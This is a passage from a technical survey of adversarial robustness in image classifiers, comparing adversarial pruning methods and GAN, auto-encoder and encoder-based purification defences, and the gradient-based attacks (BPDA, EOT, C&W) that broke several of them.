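2. Attack the masked network with PGD and compute the loss.
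3. Update all the scores by gradient descent, including those of masked weights.
4. Repeat, then fix the mask and fine-tune the surviving weights adversarially.

The mask in step 3 jumps between 0 and 1, so it has no useful derivative. On the backward pass, HYDRA instead treats the mask as if it were equal to the scores. This is the idea behind BPDA, used here for defence. For a masked weight w, the gradient is w times the slope of the loss at that connection, which is roughly how much the loss would change if the weight were restored. If restoring it would make the attack less damaging, its score grows, and it may replace another weight.

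The starting scores are crucial. Sehwag and colleagues set them in proportion to the trained weights, so the search starts from the mask that keeps the largest weights in each layer and improves on it. Before pruning, an adversarially trained VGG16 had an accuracy of 51.9% on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD with 10 restarts.

| How the mask was chosen | 90% sparse | 95% sparse | 99% sparse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
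| HYDRA | 49.5 | 48.7 | 41.7 |
| Removing the smallest weights | 47.7 | 45.2 | 34.1 |
| Learned scores, random start | 44.9 | 42.1 | 36.5 |
| Sparse network trained from scratch | 45.6 | 42.3 | 24.6 |

Learned scores that start from random values do worse than removing the smallest weights, except at 99% sparsity. Sehwag and colleagues also checked for gradient masking with up to 1,000 PGD steps, 100 restarts and an ensemble that included gradient-free attacks. The pruned networks followed the same trend as the unpruned ones.

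HYDRA prunes the same share of every layer, which leaves small layers with very few weights. In the MNIST network from the first section, assuming 3 by 3 filters, the first layer has 32 filters with 288 weights in total, and the fully connected layer has 3.2 million. At 99% sparsity, the fully connected layer keeps 32,000 weights and the first layer keeps three, so at least 29 of the 32 filters are empty and the rest of the network receives almost no useful input.

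*Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (2024) presents HARP, which learns a quota for how many weights to prune in each layer and scores for choosing which ones. In an ablation that trained the quotas and scores separately, quotas alone helped most at moderate to high compression, while scores became more important at extreme compression. Combining the two worked best throughout.

### The benchmark

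Only 9 of the 26 methods in the survey had originally faced AutoAttack. The other 17 relied mainly on PGD, and three of the 26 ran it with fewer than ten steps. Piras and colleagues therefore took the 11 methods with working code, pruned two architectures on two datasets at three levels of sparsity, and ran AutoAttack on the resulting 168 networks at a budget of 8/255. (Some methods count twice because they can prune single weights or whole filters.)

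These are the robust accuracies for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, for the methods that prune single weights after training:

| Method | Unpruned | 90% sparse | 95% sparse | 99% sparse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HARP | 49.5 | 45.4 | 45.7 | 45.5 |
| HYDRA | 46.9 | 43.3 | 42.5 | 38.8 |
| RADMM | 44.4 | 43.7 | 42.6 | 37.2 |
| PwoA | 49.5 | 45.4 | 41.3 | 29.0 |
| MAD | 43.5 | 41.1 | 39.0 | 29.3 |

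RADMM penalises weights during adversarial training until many are close to zero. PwoA fine-tunes the pruned network to imitate the robust one, and MAD estimates how much each weight matters under attack. (The MAD figures may be too low, because Piras and colleagues could not reproduce its published CIFAR-10 results and fell about five points short.)

Every method loses some robustness at 90% sparsity, and all but HARP lose much more by 99%. HARP loses four points at 90% and no more by 99%, where the network still resists attack on 45.5% of the images. FlyingBird, which prunes during training and also adjusts the sparsity of each layer, reached 46.5%, 46.1% and 42.0%. Piras and colleagues suspect that both methods do better because they set sparsity separately for each layer.

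They supported this with an experiment that needed little compute. Removing the smallest weights with equal sparsity in each layer gave 39.7% at 90% sparsity and 30.0% at 99%. Taking the layer quotas from LAMP, a formula that needs no training, raised these figures to 42.2% and 37.0%. This method beats MAD at all three levels of sparsity, and few of the papers with elaborate scoring rules had compared them with such a simple method.

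Published PGD figures were about 2 to 6 points higher than the new AutoAttack results. TwinRep's published figure for the ResNet at 90% sparsity was 49.3%, while the benchmark measured 42.9%. The comparison is rough, since Piras and colleagues retrained the networks and sometimes had to match slightly different sparsities. The gap also doesn't suggest that pruning masks gradients, because the plain adversarially trained ResNet in the comparison of channel-suppression methods had a similar gap of about five points.

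The ranking also depends on the perturbation budget. Piras and colleagues used an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, which gives accuracy at every budget in one run. HARP was the most robust at small budgets, FlyingBird led only in a narrow range around 8/255, and HYDRA led at larger budgets. Researchers who tune their methods at 8/255 may be getting gains that hold at few other budgets.

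Most of these networks would run no faster on ordinary hardware, which gains little from zeros scattered through a layer. Removing whole filters makes a network smaller, but reduces robustness more than removing single weights. At 90% sparsity, HARP scored 45.4% with weight pruning and 41.6% with filter pruning. TwinRep was the exception, scoring 44.3% with filter pruning.

### Small gains, and whether they last

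In a few cases, pruning raised robust accuracy. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers from street photographs, the unpruned ResNet had a robust accuracy of 42.1%. Pruned with HARP, it reached 45.4% at 90% sparsity and 46.0% at 95%, but fell to 34.4% at 99%. HYDRA raised VGG16's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 42.8% to 43.8%. Sehwag and colleagues had seen accuracy under PGD rise from 44.2% to 45.1% in one of their own tests.

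Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, repeated many of these runs with a different training recipe, using TRADES throughout. They also measured robustness before fine-tuning, when the network consists of the original weights with most of them set to zero. These are HARP's AutoAttack results for the 18-layer ResNet:

| Dataset and stage | Unpruned | 80% sparse | 90% sparse | 95% sparse | 99% sparse |
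| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, mask only | 49.4 | 48.9 | 49.4 | 49.0 | 41.0 |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | 49.4 | 48.9 | 49.5 | 48.3 | 42.2 |
| SVHN, mask only | 42.1 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 41.7 | 40.8 |
| SVHN, fine-tuned | 42.1 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 38.2 | 35.2 |

On CIFAR-10, HARP does not show the four-point loss in robust accuracy that it had in the benchmark. Fine-tuning in the benchmark may have traded robust accuracy for clean accuracy, which rose from 81.3% to 83.4%. Here, clean accuracy stayed at about 81.6%.

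On SVHN, the benchmark's three-point gain has become a two-point loss, apparently from the same unpruned network. The mask alone gained seven points at 90% sparsity, but 100 epochs of fine-tuning then lost nine. Overfitting during fine-tuning would explain the drop. Whatever the cause, the effect on SVHN can be positive or negative depending on the training recipe, so HARP's gain there is poor evidence that pruning itself adds robustness.

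S2AP tries to make the mask search more stable, because small changes in the scores can swap many weights in and out. At each step, it first nudges the scores in the direction that raises the adversarial loss most, then updates them to lower the loss at that worse point. The search takes about 15% longer. At 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10, S2AP raised HARP's ResNet from 49.5% to 50.3%.

Much of that may come from the fine-tuning, which S2AP also changes by applying the same kind of nudge to the weights. Before fine-tuning, its masks scored only 0.2 points higher than HARP's at 90% sparsity, and 0.6 points lower at 95%. Scores vary by about 0.7 points between runs, so neither difference means much. The masks helped HYDRA more, particularly on VGG16.

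*S2AP* also reports what its authors believe is the first adversarial pruning of a vision transformer, an architecture that treats an image as a sequence of patches. After pruning with HYDRA, the transformer had 26.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 20% sparsity and 24.7% at 50%. These figures are low for so little pruning, but the network was weak to begin with, at about 64% clean accuracy.

### Capacity and overfitting

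Piras and colleagues expect pruning to be harder on robust networks than on ordinary ones. A robust network has to correctly classify every altered version of an image within the perturbation budget, as well as the image itself. This may take a more complicated decision boundary, which needs more weights.

Suppose class A has images at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and class B has one at (2, 1). The straight line y = 0.5 separates them. Now let an attacker move each coordinate by up to 0.6, so that each image becomes a square. The squares don't overlap, but no straight line separates them, because B's square reaches down to 0.4 and the two A squares on either side of it reach up to 0.6. A V-shaped boundary does the job:

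y = |x − 2| − 0.5

A network can draw a V-shaped boundary centred at x = 2 with two ReLU units, since |x − 2| = ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(2 − x). If a designer prunes one unit, the boundary can rise on only one side. Fine-tuning can still recover the boundary y = 0.5 and classify all three clean images correctly, but no setting of the remaining unit protects all three from the attacker.

If this happens in real networks, pruning should reduce robust accuracy before clean accuracy, and it does. In the S2AP experiments on ImageNet, pruning a 50-layer ResNet to 90% sparsity with HARP reduced clean accuracy from 60.3% to 54.9% and robust accuracy from 36.8% to 24.1%. At 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10, the smaller ResNet lost less than one percentage point of clean accuracy but seven points of robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues had already seen the same problem in networks that were small to begin with,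 which gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

Pruning may also improve robustness through regularisation, since a large network can overfit the adversarial images it trains on and removing weights may limit that. Together with the loss of capacity, this effect would explain why Guo and colleagues saw robustness rise with sparsity and then fall. The turning point would depend on how much spare capacity a network has, which fits the larger losses on ImageNet, a dataset with a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10.

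Pruning has produced only small gains in robust accuracy when tested with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. HARP took a wide ResNet from 50.1% to 50.6% at 95% sparsity, with a variation of 0.8 points between runs. The largest gain in the S2AP experiments came from removing whole channels from VGG16 until it needed a quarter of the computation, which raised robust accuracy from 45.1% to 47.4%. Cutting the computation to a fifteenth lowered it to 37.4%. The 47.4% network also had 100 more epochs of adversarial training than the unpruned one, so a fairer test would give the unpruned network the same fine-tuning.

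## Projecting images onto what a GAN can produce

Unlike pruning, which changes the classifier, Defense-GAN replaces the image with a close match from a GAN's generator. The generator is trained only on clean images, which is meant to keep it from reproducing the attacker's changes. In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa tested the defence on handwritten digits, clothing and faces.

### Searching for the closest image

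The defender trains a GAN on the classifier's training images, without their labels. To classify an image x, the defence looks for the latent vector whose output is closest to it,

z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖²

and gives G(z*) to the classifier in place of x. This replacement is a projection of x onto the generator's range, the set of all images that the generator can produce. The defence searches for z* by gradient descent:

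1. Draw a random latent vector z.
2. Compute G(z) and its squared distance from x.
3. Move z a little in the direction that reduces the distance, and go back to step 2, for L steps in all.
4. Repeat the whole search from R random starting points and keep the closest image.

Most of the tests used L = 200 steps and R = 10 starts, so classifying one image takes 2,000 evaluations of the generator, each with a gradient computation. On a single GPU, this took about 0.7 seconds for a 28 by 28 image, compared with 0.5 seconds for one start. The difference is small because the starts can run in parallel.

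The defender has to choose L and R carefully. These are results for one MNIST classifier trained on reconstructed digits, where the attacker ran FGSM on a substitute network with a budget of 0.3 per pixel:

| Steps (L) | Starts (R) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 70.4% | 53.3% |
| 100 | 20 | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| 25 | 10 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 200 | 10 | 98.6% | 92.1% |
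| 400 | 10 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,600 | 10 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

From a single starting point, the search often gets stuck on the wrong digit, and the classifier misclassifies 30% of clean images. Adding steps keeps improving clean accuracy, but accuracy under attack falls after a few hundred steps. By then the search has matched the digit and starts to match the adversarial changes too, which means the generator can produce some of them.

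### The assumption about adversarial changes

A 28 by 28 image has 784 pixel values, and nearly all combinations of values look like static. Handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways, such as slant, thickness and the size of a loop. Researchers therefore picture natural images as a manifold, a curved surface with many fewer dimensions than the space around it. Defense-GAN assumes that clean images lie close to this surface, that the generator's range approximates it, and that adversarial changes mostly point away from it.

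The last assumption is a good one for random noise, but an attacker doesn't choose directions at random. If the surface were flat and had 20 dimensions, projecting random noise onto it would leave about √(20/784), or 16%, of the noise's length.

Suppose the linear classifier with weights (1, 3) is used with a generator that can only produce points whose second value is 0.1. Projection then resets an input's second value to 0.1 and keeps the first. The input (1, 0.1) has a score of 1.3 and an l-infinity distance of 0.325 to the decision boundary. With projection, changes to the second value have no effect, so the attacker has to lower the first value by 1.3, which is four times the original distance.

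Now suppose a person would give the positive label to every point on this line with a first value above −1. The classifier gives it only to those above −0.3, so it mislabels the points in between. The input (−0.2, 0.1) has a score of 0.1, and an attacker who lowers its first value by slightly more than 0.1 gets a misclassified point that the generator can produce exactly. Projection leaves that point unchanged, so the defence also requires the classifier to label images within the generator's range correctly.

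Samangouei and colleagues cite a proof that, if a GAN has enough capacity and trains successfully, the average distance from a real image to the closest generated one tends to zero. This suggests that projection will do little harm to clean images. The proof doesn't cover attacked images, and Samangouei and colleagues only hypothesize that projection removes adversarial noise.

### What the Defense-GAN tests measured

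The white-box attacks were FGSM, FGSM after a small random step, and the C&W attack. The black-box attacker had 150 images, extended them with synthetic ones, labelled these by querying the classifier, trained a substitute network on them and ran FGSM on that. Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but contains pictures of clothing. These are the accuracies, in percent, of one of the four classifiers tested, at a budget of 0.3:

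| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, Defense-GAN | Fashion-MNIST, no defence | Fashion-MNIST, Defense-GAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.7 | – | 93.5 | – |
| White-box FGSM | 21.7 | 98.8 | 10.2 | 87.9 |
| White-box FGSM after a random step | 17.9 | 98.8 | 10.2 | 88.8 |
| Black-box FGSM, substitute B | 63.4 | 93.1 | 51.3 | 58.6 |
| Black-box FGSM, substitute E | 54.3 | 91.4 | 36.5 | 47.9 |

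The defence appears to work very well against white-box attacks. C&W left the defended classifier's accuracy on MNIST at 98.9%, even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. But black-box attacks reduced accuracy more than white-box attacks in every comparison, with a difference of 40 points on Fashion-MNIST when the attacker used substitute E.

Both results are among the symptoms of masked gradients listed earlier. Samangouei and colleagues explain the cause, which is that the attacker's gradient has to pass through all 200 steps of the search, and they present this difficulty as an advantage. As evidence, they report that accuracy under white-box FGSM was 98.8% with 200 steps but only 94.7% with 25. The lower figure may have little to do with the attack, though, since the table above shows that a similar classifier lost several points of accuracy on clean images with 25 steps.

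Adversarial training did much worse than Defense-GAN under most of the white-box attacks, but it was a weak baseline because it was trained only on FGSM images.

The face task was to classify gender in 64 by 64 pixel photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. With only two starts, Defense-GAN kept accuracy above 90% under both versions of FGSM and between 75% and 82% under C&W.

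Samangouei and colleagues also suggest using the reconstruction error ‖G(z*) − x‖² to detect attacks, flagging an image as adversarial if its error exceeds a threshold. This worked well for FGSM at large budgets, particularly with many steps and starts, but small perturbations were hard to detect without also flagging many clean images.

### Adversarial digits that the generator can draw

Athalye and colleagues asked whether the generator's range contains adversarial examples. They searched over latent vectors instead of pixels, minimising

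‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is low when the classifier is wrong and c sets how much that matters relative to staying close to x. The search starts from the latent vector that best reproduces x. This is the reparameterisation described earlier, so the gradient never enters the defence's own loop.

The attack found a misclassified image for every digit, in under a minute each. The average l2 change was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an attack on the undefended classifier. (The published figures divide the l2 norm by 784, which gives 0.0027 and 0.0019.) So even with a perfect projection, the attacker would only have to change the image about 1.5 times as much. Detecting attacks by reconstruction error would do no better, because an image the generator can produce exactly may have a smaller error than a clean one.

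These images failed against the actual defence. Its search is imperfect, so when given an image in the generator's range, it usually returns a slightly different one. If the attack image was only just misclassified, the returned image can fall on the correct side of the decision boundary.

Athalye and colleagues therefore attacked the real defence with BPDA. The attack succeeded on 45% of the digits, leaving 55% accuracy, with l2 changes of up to 4.0. It was the only partial success in their study. Defense-GAN's remaining protection came from errors in its search, but the argument for the defence assumes that the projection is accurate.

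### Attacking through the latent space

*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) had independently described almost the same defence, called Invert and Classify. It also searches for the closest image in a generator's range, but rejects the input if that image is further away than a threshold η. Defense-GAN can use its reconstruction error to reject inputs in the same way. The generator may come from a GAN or from a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which one network compresses an image into a latent vector and another rebuilds it.

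In the 2019 version of the paper, Jalal and colleagues no longer recommend this defence and use it to derive an attack. Suppose an image x and its altered version x′ differ by at most ε, and the defence accepts both. Each then lies within η of its reconstruction, so by the triangle inequality

‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε

With η = 1 and ε = 0.5, for example, the two reconstructions are at most 2.5 apart. The attacker can therefore look for any two latent vectors whose images are that close but receive different labels. Jalal and colleagues call this the overpowered attack because the attacker chooses both images and decides where the defence's search ends. If this attacker finds no such pair, no ordinary attacker can succeed.

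The converse doesn't hold. On CelebA, 93% of the pairs found by the attack were close enough, and in 57% of those, the two images received different labels. None of them fooled the complete defence, which Jalal and colleagues attribute to the imperfect projection. They also claim that the attack reduces Invert and Classify to 0% accuracy, but this figure seems to apply to an ideal projection.

To break Defense-GAN itself, they had to start from a given test image and find an attack that survives the errors in the search. They maximised

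average over u of loss( C(G(z) + σu), y ), with ‖G(z) − x‖ ≤ 4.0

where u is a random direction of length 1 and σ sets the amount of noise. The noise imitates the difference between the attack image and whatever the defence will reconstruct. By averaging over 100 random directions at each step, the attacker looks for an image whose whole neighbourhood in the pixel space is misclassified. This is EOT applied to search error.

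The attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 3%, compared with 55% under BPDA. In that test the defence used Athalye and colleagues' settings of 20,000 steps and 20 starts. With the original 200 steps and 10 starts, the reconstructions varied more from run to run, so Jalal and colleagues tried noise levels from 1 to 3.5 for each image, which left accuracy at 5%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) likewise treats this attack as the one that broke Defense-GAN.

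An l2 budget of 4.0 is large for MNIST, enough to turn 16 black pixels white. Despite the 3%, the defence could therefore still give some protection against smaller changes, and the attack within the generator's range did need a larger change than an attack on the undefended classifier. But the budget is fair by the standard of the FGSM tests in *Defense-GAN*, which let every pixel change by 0.3 and so allow an l2 change of up to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4.

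### Training on pairs from the generator

If the classifier makes mistakes within the generator's range, a defender can try to correct them by training. The proposal of Jalal and colleagues is to minimise, over the classifier's weights,

μ · [ max over close pairs z, z′ of L(C(G(z)), C(G(z′))) ] + (1 − μ) · ordinary training loss

where μ, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms. The inner maximum searches over latent vectors, which have far fewer dimensions than images, and its pairs need not resemble any training image. Jalal and colleagues had noticed that PGD training on MNIST reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images but levelled off at about 90% on the test images. They hoped that new images from the generator would close this gap.

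In practice they started from a network trained against PGD. They repeatedly attacked it to get 50 pairs, took one small gradient step to make the labels within each pair agree, and then did five more epochs of PGD training. After about ten rounds, they tested the network under 100-step PGD on real test images:

| l2 budget | PGD training | TRADES | PGD training plus latent pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
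| 1.5 | 89.9% | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| 2.5 | 75.9% | 68.9% | 95.2% |

The gain at 1.5 is large for a method that adds about ten small gradient steps, and the result at 2.5 is suspicious. All three networks were trained at a budget of 1.5. When the budget rose to 2.5, the two baselines lost 14 and 23 points, while the new network lost only one. Either the new network is robust to much larger changes than it was trained on, or PGD stopped working properly. A query-only attack could help distinguish these explanations, but all the published robustness figures for this network come from PGD.

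The method depends on a good generator. If real images lie far from the generator's range, η has to be large, and the attacker may then pick pairs that should have different labels. Jalal and colleagues report that with too many pairs, the classifier may overfit to flaws in the generated images and end up guessing at random. They used a VAE for the MNIST experiment, so the improvement isn't evidence about GANs in particular.

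On CelebA, training against the overpowered attack reduced the share of valid pairs with different labels from 57% to 22%. The classifier also became less confident about faces with features of both classes.

### Why the method fails on CIFAR-10

Samangouei and colleagues didn't report results on CIFAR-10, but Lin, Samangouei and colleagues (2019) found in *Invert and Defend* that Defense-GAN reduced a classifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 95% to 44%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues was slightly more accurate than that even under 20-step PGD. Defense-GAN reduced clean accuracy much less on simpler data, from 99% to 98% on MNIST and from 92% to 81% on Fashion-MNIST.

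Matching an image's pixels more closely doesn't necessarily make the reconstruction easier to classify. Lin and colleagues compared searching for the latent vector with predicting it using a trained network called an encoder. The search had a lower mean squared error than the encoder (0.03 compared with 0.10), but the classifier labelled only 44% of the search's reconstructions correctly, compared with 59% of the encoder's.

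Squared error gives every pixel equal weight, so a reconstruction of a frog can score well if it is a blurred shape of the right colour on the right background, even if it no longer looks like a frog. This is less of a problem for MNIST digits because most of their pixels are plain background and the stroke's shape determines the class. CIFAR-10 photographs vary in background, lighting and pose, and a GAN learns to generate only some of that variety. For a photograph outside the generator's range, the search returns whatever generated image has similar colours.

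### Starting from an encoder

Lin and colleagues' own defence, InvGAN, starts its search from the encoder's estimate of the latent vector, so it does not need random restarts. They train the encoder without real images, teaching it to recover a sampled latent vector z from the generated image G(z). Further losses make the rebuilt images sharp and similar to the originals. In the main experiments, the search runs for 1,000 steps at test time.

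This raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44% to 66%, still 29 points below the undefended classifier. Under BPDA, InvGAN kept 87% accuracy on MNIST and 71% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 79% and 59% for Defense-GAN. However, other attacks had already reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 55% and then 3%. The settings differ, but an attack that leaves Defense-GAN at 79% is probably too weak to show how robust InvGAN is.

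The CIFAR-10 results are even weaker evidence of robustness. Lin and colleagues also tried an attack that computes gradients through the encoder and generator, and InvGAN kept 61% accuracy. But the same attack left the undefended classifier at 84%, so the attack was very weak. They omitted the BPDA results because the perturbations were plainly visible, and concluded that small perturbations rarely defeat InvGAN. An attack with a fixed limit on perturbation size would have tested this directly.

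One of their observations does support projection. When they attacked the classifier alone, the attack mostly changed the background of the MNIST digits. To fool the complete defence, BPDA had to erase parts of the strokes, a change that a person might also care about.

*Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (2022) removes the separate classifier. Its generator takes a class as well as a latent vector, and the method chooses the class for which the generator can produce the closest match to the input image. According to the paper, this doesn't obfuscate gradients, unlike Defense-GAN. It also avoids the risk of a classifier misclassifying generated images, but the label still depends on finding good matches.

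### StyleGAN and faces

Newer generators draw much better images. StyleGAN2, published in 2020, produces realistic faces at high resolution, so a poor match should be less of a problem. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) compared three ways of projecting faces onto its range. The classifier had to decide whether the person was wearing glasses, and the attack combined BPDA and EOT at an l-infinity budget of 16/255:

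| How the defence finds the latent vectors | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| Encoder, then search | 99.4% | 26.4% |
| Encoder alone | 94.0% | 75.0% |

The two methods that use a search preserved clean images best but gave little protection against attack. A VAE in the same comparison had 99.4% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack. A projection that reproduces the image faithfully can also reproduce the adversarial changes, as with the 1,600-step search on MNIST. The encoder alone discards more detail, which lowers clean accuracy but may also remove more of the attack.

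Its 75% probably overstates its robustness. An encoder followed by a generator is an ordinary feed-forward network, so an attacker can compute exact gradients through it without BPDA's approximation. The comparison used BPDA so that every purification method would face the same attack. Jalal and colleagues note that direct attacks had already broken MagNet and APE-GAN, two earlier defences with differentiable purifiers.

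Serez, Cristani and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks*, discard detail on purpose. StyleGAN2 takes a series of latent vectors, where the early ones control coarse properties such as the shape of a face and the later ones control fine texture. Their defence encodes the image into vectors zᵢᵉ, draws random vectors zᵢˢ, and mixes the two at each level i:

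zᵢ = (1 − αᵢ) · zᵢᵉ + αᵢ · zᵢˢ

A level keeps the image's own information when α = 0 and gets entirely new content when α = 1. The defender sets α low for coarse levels and high for fine ones, so the purified picture might show the same type of car in a different colour. The generator needs no further training. The defender only has to choose the values of α, by a rule of thumb or with an automatic search that tests them on FGSM images.

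Serez and colleagues argue that this makes attacks difficult, because the attacker has to change coarse properties of the image using imperceptible changes to its pixels. The argument assumes that the encoder is robust. But the encoder is a neural network, so a small change to its input could greatly shift its estimate of a coarse property, just as it can shift a classifier's scores.

They tested the defence on gender and identity in CelebA and on four types of car, and report that it competes with purifiers trained for the purpose. They attacked it with white-box versions of DeepFool and C&W with EOT, a more serious test than most earlier inversion defences faced. But both attacks look for the smallest change that flips the label, so they share the weakness that led Croce and Hein to drop FAB from their tests of randomised defences. PGD with EOT would be harder to resist because it uses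 the whole perturbation budget to push an image well past the boundary.

Moving the projection to a modern latent space doesn't seem to solve the CIFAR-10 problem by itself. In one experiment, *CLIPure* (2025) purified images in the latent space of Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model rather than a GAN. Clean accuracy was 37.9%, and robust accuracy at 8/255 was 6.9%.

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs in much of this work, and *NADD* (2026) calls them the state of the art for purification. The StyleGAN2 comparison shows why researchers switched. On the same faces and under the same attack, a diffusion model kept 90.6% accuracy, and its clean accuracy was about equal to that of the encoder alone.

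## Cleaning images with a trained network

Defense-GAN runs its generator about 2,000 times to clean one image, because it has to search for an output that matches the image. A network trained to turn attacked images back into clean ones needs only one pass, but that pass does not obstruct the attacker's gradient as Defense-GAN's search does.

### APE-GAN

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, used the generator of a GAN as the cleaner. Instead of random numbers, it takes an attacked image x′, shrinks it with convolutional layers and expands it back to full size. It learns from pairs, each consisting of a clean training image x and an FGSM version of it. Training minimises

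0.7 · (mean squared difference between G(x′) and x) + 0.3 · (1 − log D(G(x′)))

The first term, the pixel loss, penalises the difference between each pixel and its clean value. The second, the adversarial loss, is low when the discriminator D classifies the cleaned image as an original, so minimising it trains the generator to produce realistic images.

These are the error rates that Shen and colleagues report, in percent, before and after cleaning. JSMA is an attack that changes a few pixels by large amounts. The FGSM budgets are 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 8/255 on ImageNet, and the classifier differs between some rows:

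| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.8 → 1.2 | 9.9 → 10.3 | 22.9 → 24.0 |
| FGSM | 96.3 → 2.8 | 77.8 → 26.4 | 72.9 → 40.1 |
| JSMA | 97.8 → 38.6 | 94.1 → 38.3 | 98.7 → 45.0 |
| DeepFool | 97.1 → 2.2 | 98.3 → 19.2 | 98.4 → 45.9 |
| C&W, l2 | 100 → 1.5 | 100 → 30.5 | 99.7 → 26.1 |

Cleaning lowers accuracy on clean images by at most 1.1 points, but protection drops quickly beyond the perturbations used in training. On MNIST, increasing the FGSM budget from 0.3 to 0.4 raised the error rate after cleaning from 2.8% to 21.0%.

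The low error rates under DeepFool and C&W are less impressive than they look, because both attacks stop just past the decision boundary. Shen and colleagues had to store the attacked images as floating-point numbers, since rounding the pixels to the usual 256 levels seriously degraded them.

A bigger problem is that the attacker computed all these perturbations on the classifier alone. Shen and colleagues call the attacks white-box because the attacker knows everything about the classifier, but this attacker doesn't know that the cleaner exists.

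### Attacking the cleaner and the classifier together

An attacker who does know about the cleaner can treat G and the classifier f as one network. The cleaned image is then just another layer of activations, and the chain rule gives the gradient:

∇ₓ f(G(x)) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇f evaluated at the point G(x)

Here J(x) is the matrix showing how much each of the cleaner's output pixels changes with each input pixel. Standard software computes this product exactly, so the attacker needs neither BPDA nor averaging.

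A cleaner that halves the second input, the one an attacker exploits most, makes the earlier linear classifier with weights (1, 3) somewhat harder to attack. For the input (1, 0.1), an attack on the classifier alone lowers both values by 0.325, to (0.675, −0.225). The cleaner turns this into (0.675, −0.1125), which scores about 0.34 and keeps the correct label. However, the cleaner and the classifier together are a linear classifier with weights (1, 1.5), and the input's distance to its boundary is 1.15 / 2.5 = 0.46. An attacker can therefore flip the label by lowering both inputs by slightly more than 0.46. The cleaner has raised the required change by about 40%, a much smaller gain than one would infer from the failed attack.

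Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, ran the existing C&W attack on APE-GAN and the classifier as a single network. They chose a random wrong class as the target for each of 1,000 test images, and the attack succeeded every time. The average l2 change rose only from 2.04 without APE-GAN to 2.17 with it on MNIST, and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. APE-GAN even helped the attack, since its output was about 35% further from the original image than its input was, and faint lines added by the attack came out darker.

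They also attacked MagNet, whose cleaner is an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. *MagNet* (2017) trains the auto-encoder without adversarial examples and argues that this lets it generalise across attacks. A second component, the detector, rejects an image if the auto-encoder rebuilds it badly. The defender trains several auto-encoders and picks one at random. The paper claims security only against an attacker who knows the classifier and knows that MagNet is in use, but doesn't have the auto-encoders' weights.

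Carlini and Wagner attacked MagNet without its weights by training 32 auto-encoders of their own. They then searched for a small perturbation that fooled the classifier after the image passed through each of the 32, and that also evaded the corresponding detectors. The resulting images fooled the classifier when it was defended by a separate set of auto-encoders 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. MagNet raised the average l2 size of the perturbation from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

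### Training the cleaner against attacks on the whole pipeline

If an attacker can differentiate through the cleaner, a designer can train the cleaner against that attacker. Li, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, kept a trained classifier F fixed and adjusted only the weights φ of an auto-encoder A in front of it:

min over φ of E[ max over δ in S of L(F(A(x + δ)), y) + λ · D(A(x), x) ]

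The inner maximization uses PGD on the whole pipeline and is repeated as the auto-encoder learns. In the second term, D measures how much the auto-encoder changes a clean image, and λ sets the term's weight. Li and colleagues used λ = 0 on MNIST and λ = 1 on CIFAR-10.

They compared the result with HGD, a similar cleaner that learned from adversarial images made in advance on the classifier alone, and with adversarial training of the classifier itself. The MNIST accuracies below, in percent, come from white-box attacks on 1,000 test images. For Defense-GAN, the attacker used BPDA:

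| Defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD | C&W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HGD | 98.3 | 57.1 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Defense-GAN | 92.2 | 87.8 | 44.0 | 36.5 |
| Adversarially trained auto-encoder | 99.1 | 96.9 | 94.8 | 82.7 |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 99.5 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 93.0 |

The rise in accuracy under PGD from 1.3% to 94.8% comes largely from attacking the pipeline during training. The C&W results are weaker evidence. That attack has no limit on perturbation size, so a working version should reduce the accuracy of any of these classifiers to zero, and the 82.7% and 93.0% suggest that it stopped too early.

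On CIFAR-10, the auto-encoder kept 43.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 48.2% for the adversarially trained classifier. The main drawback of adversarial training is that it lowers accuracy on clean images, and the auto-encoder lowered it further, from 89.2% to 63.5%, compared with 71.1% for adversarial training.

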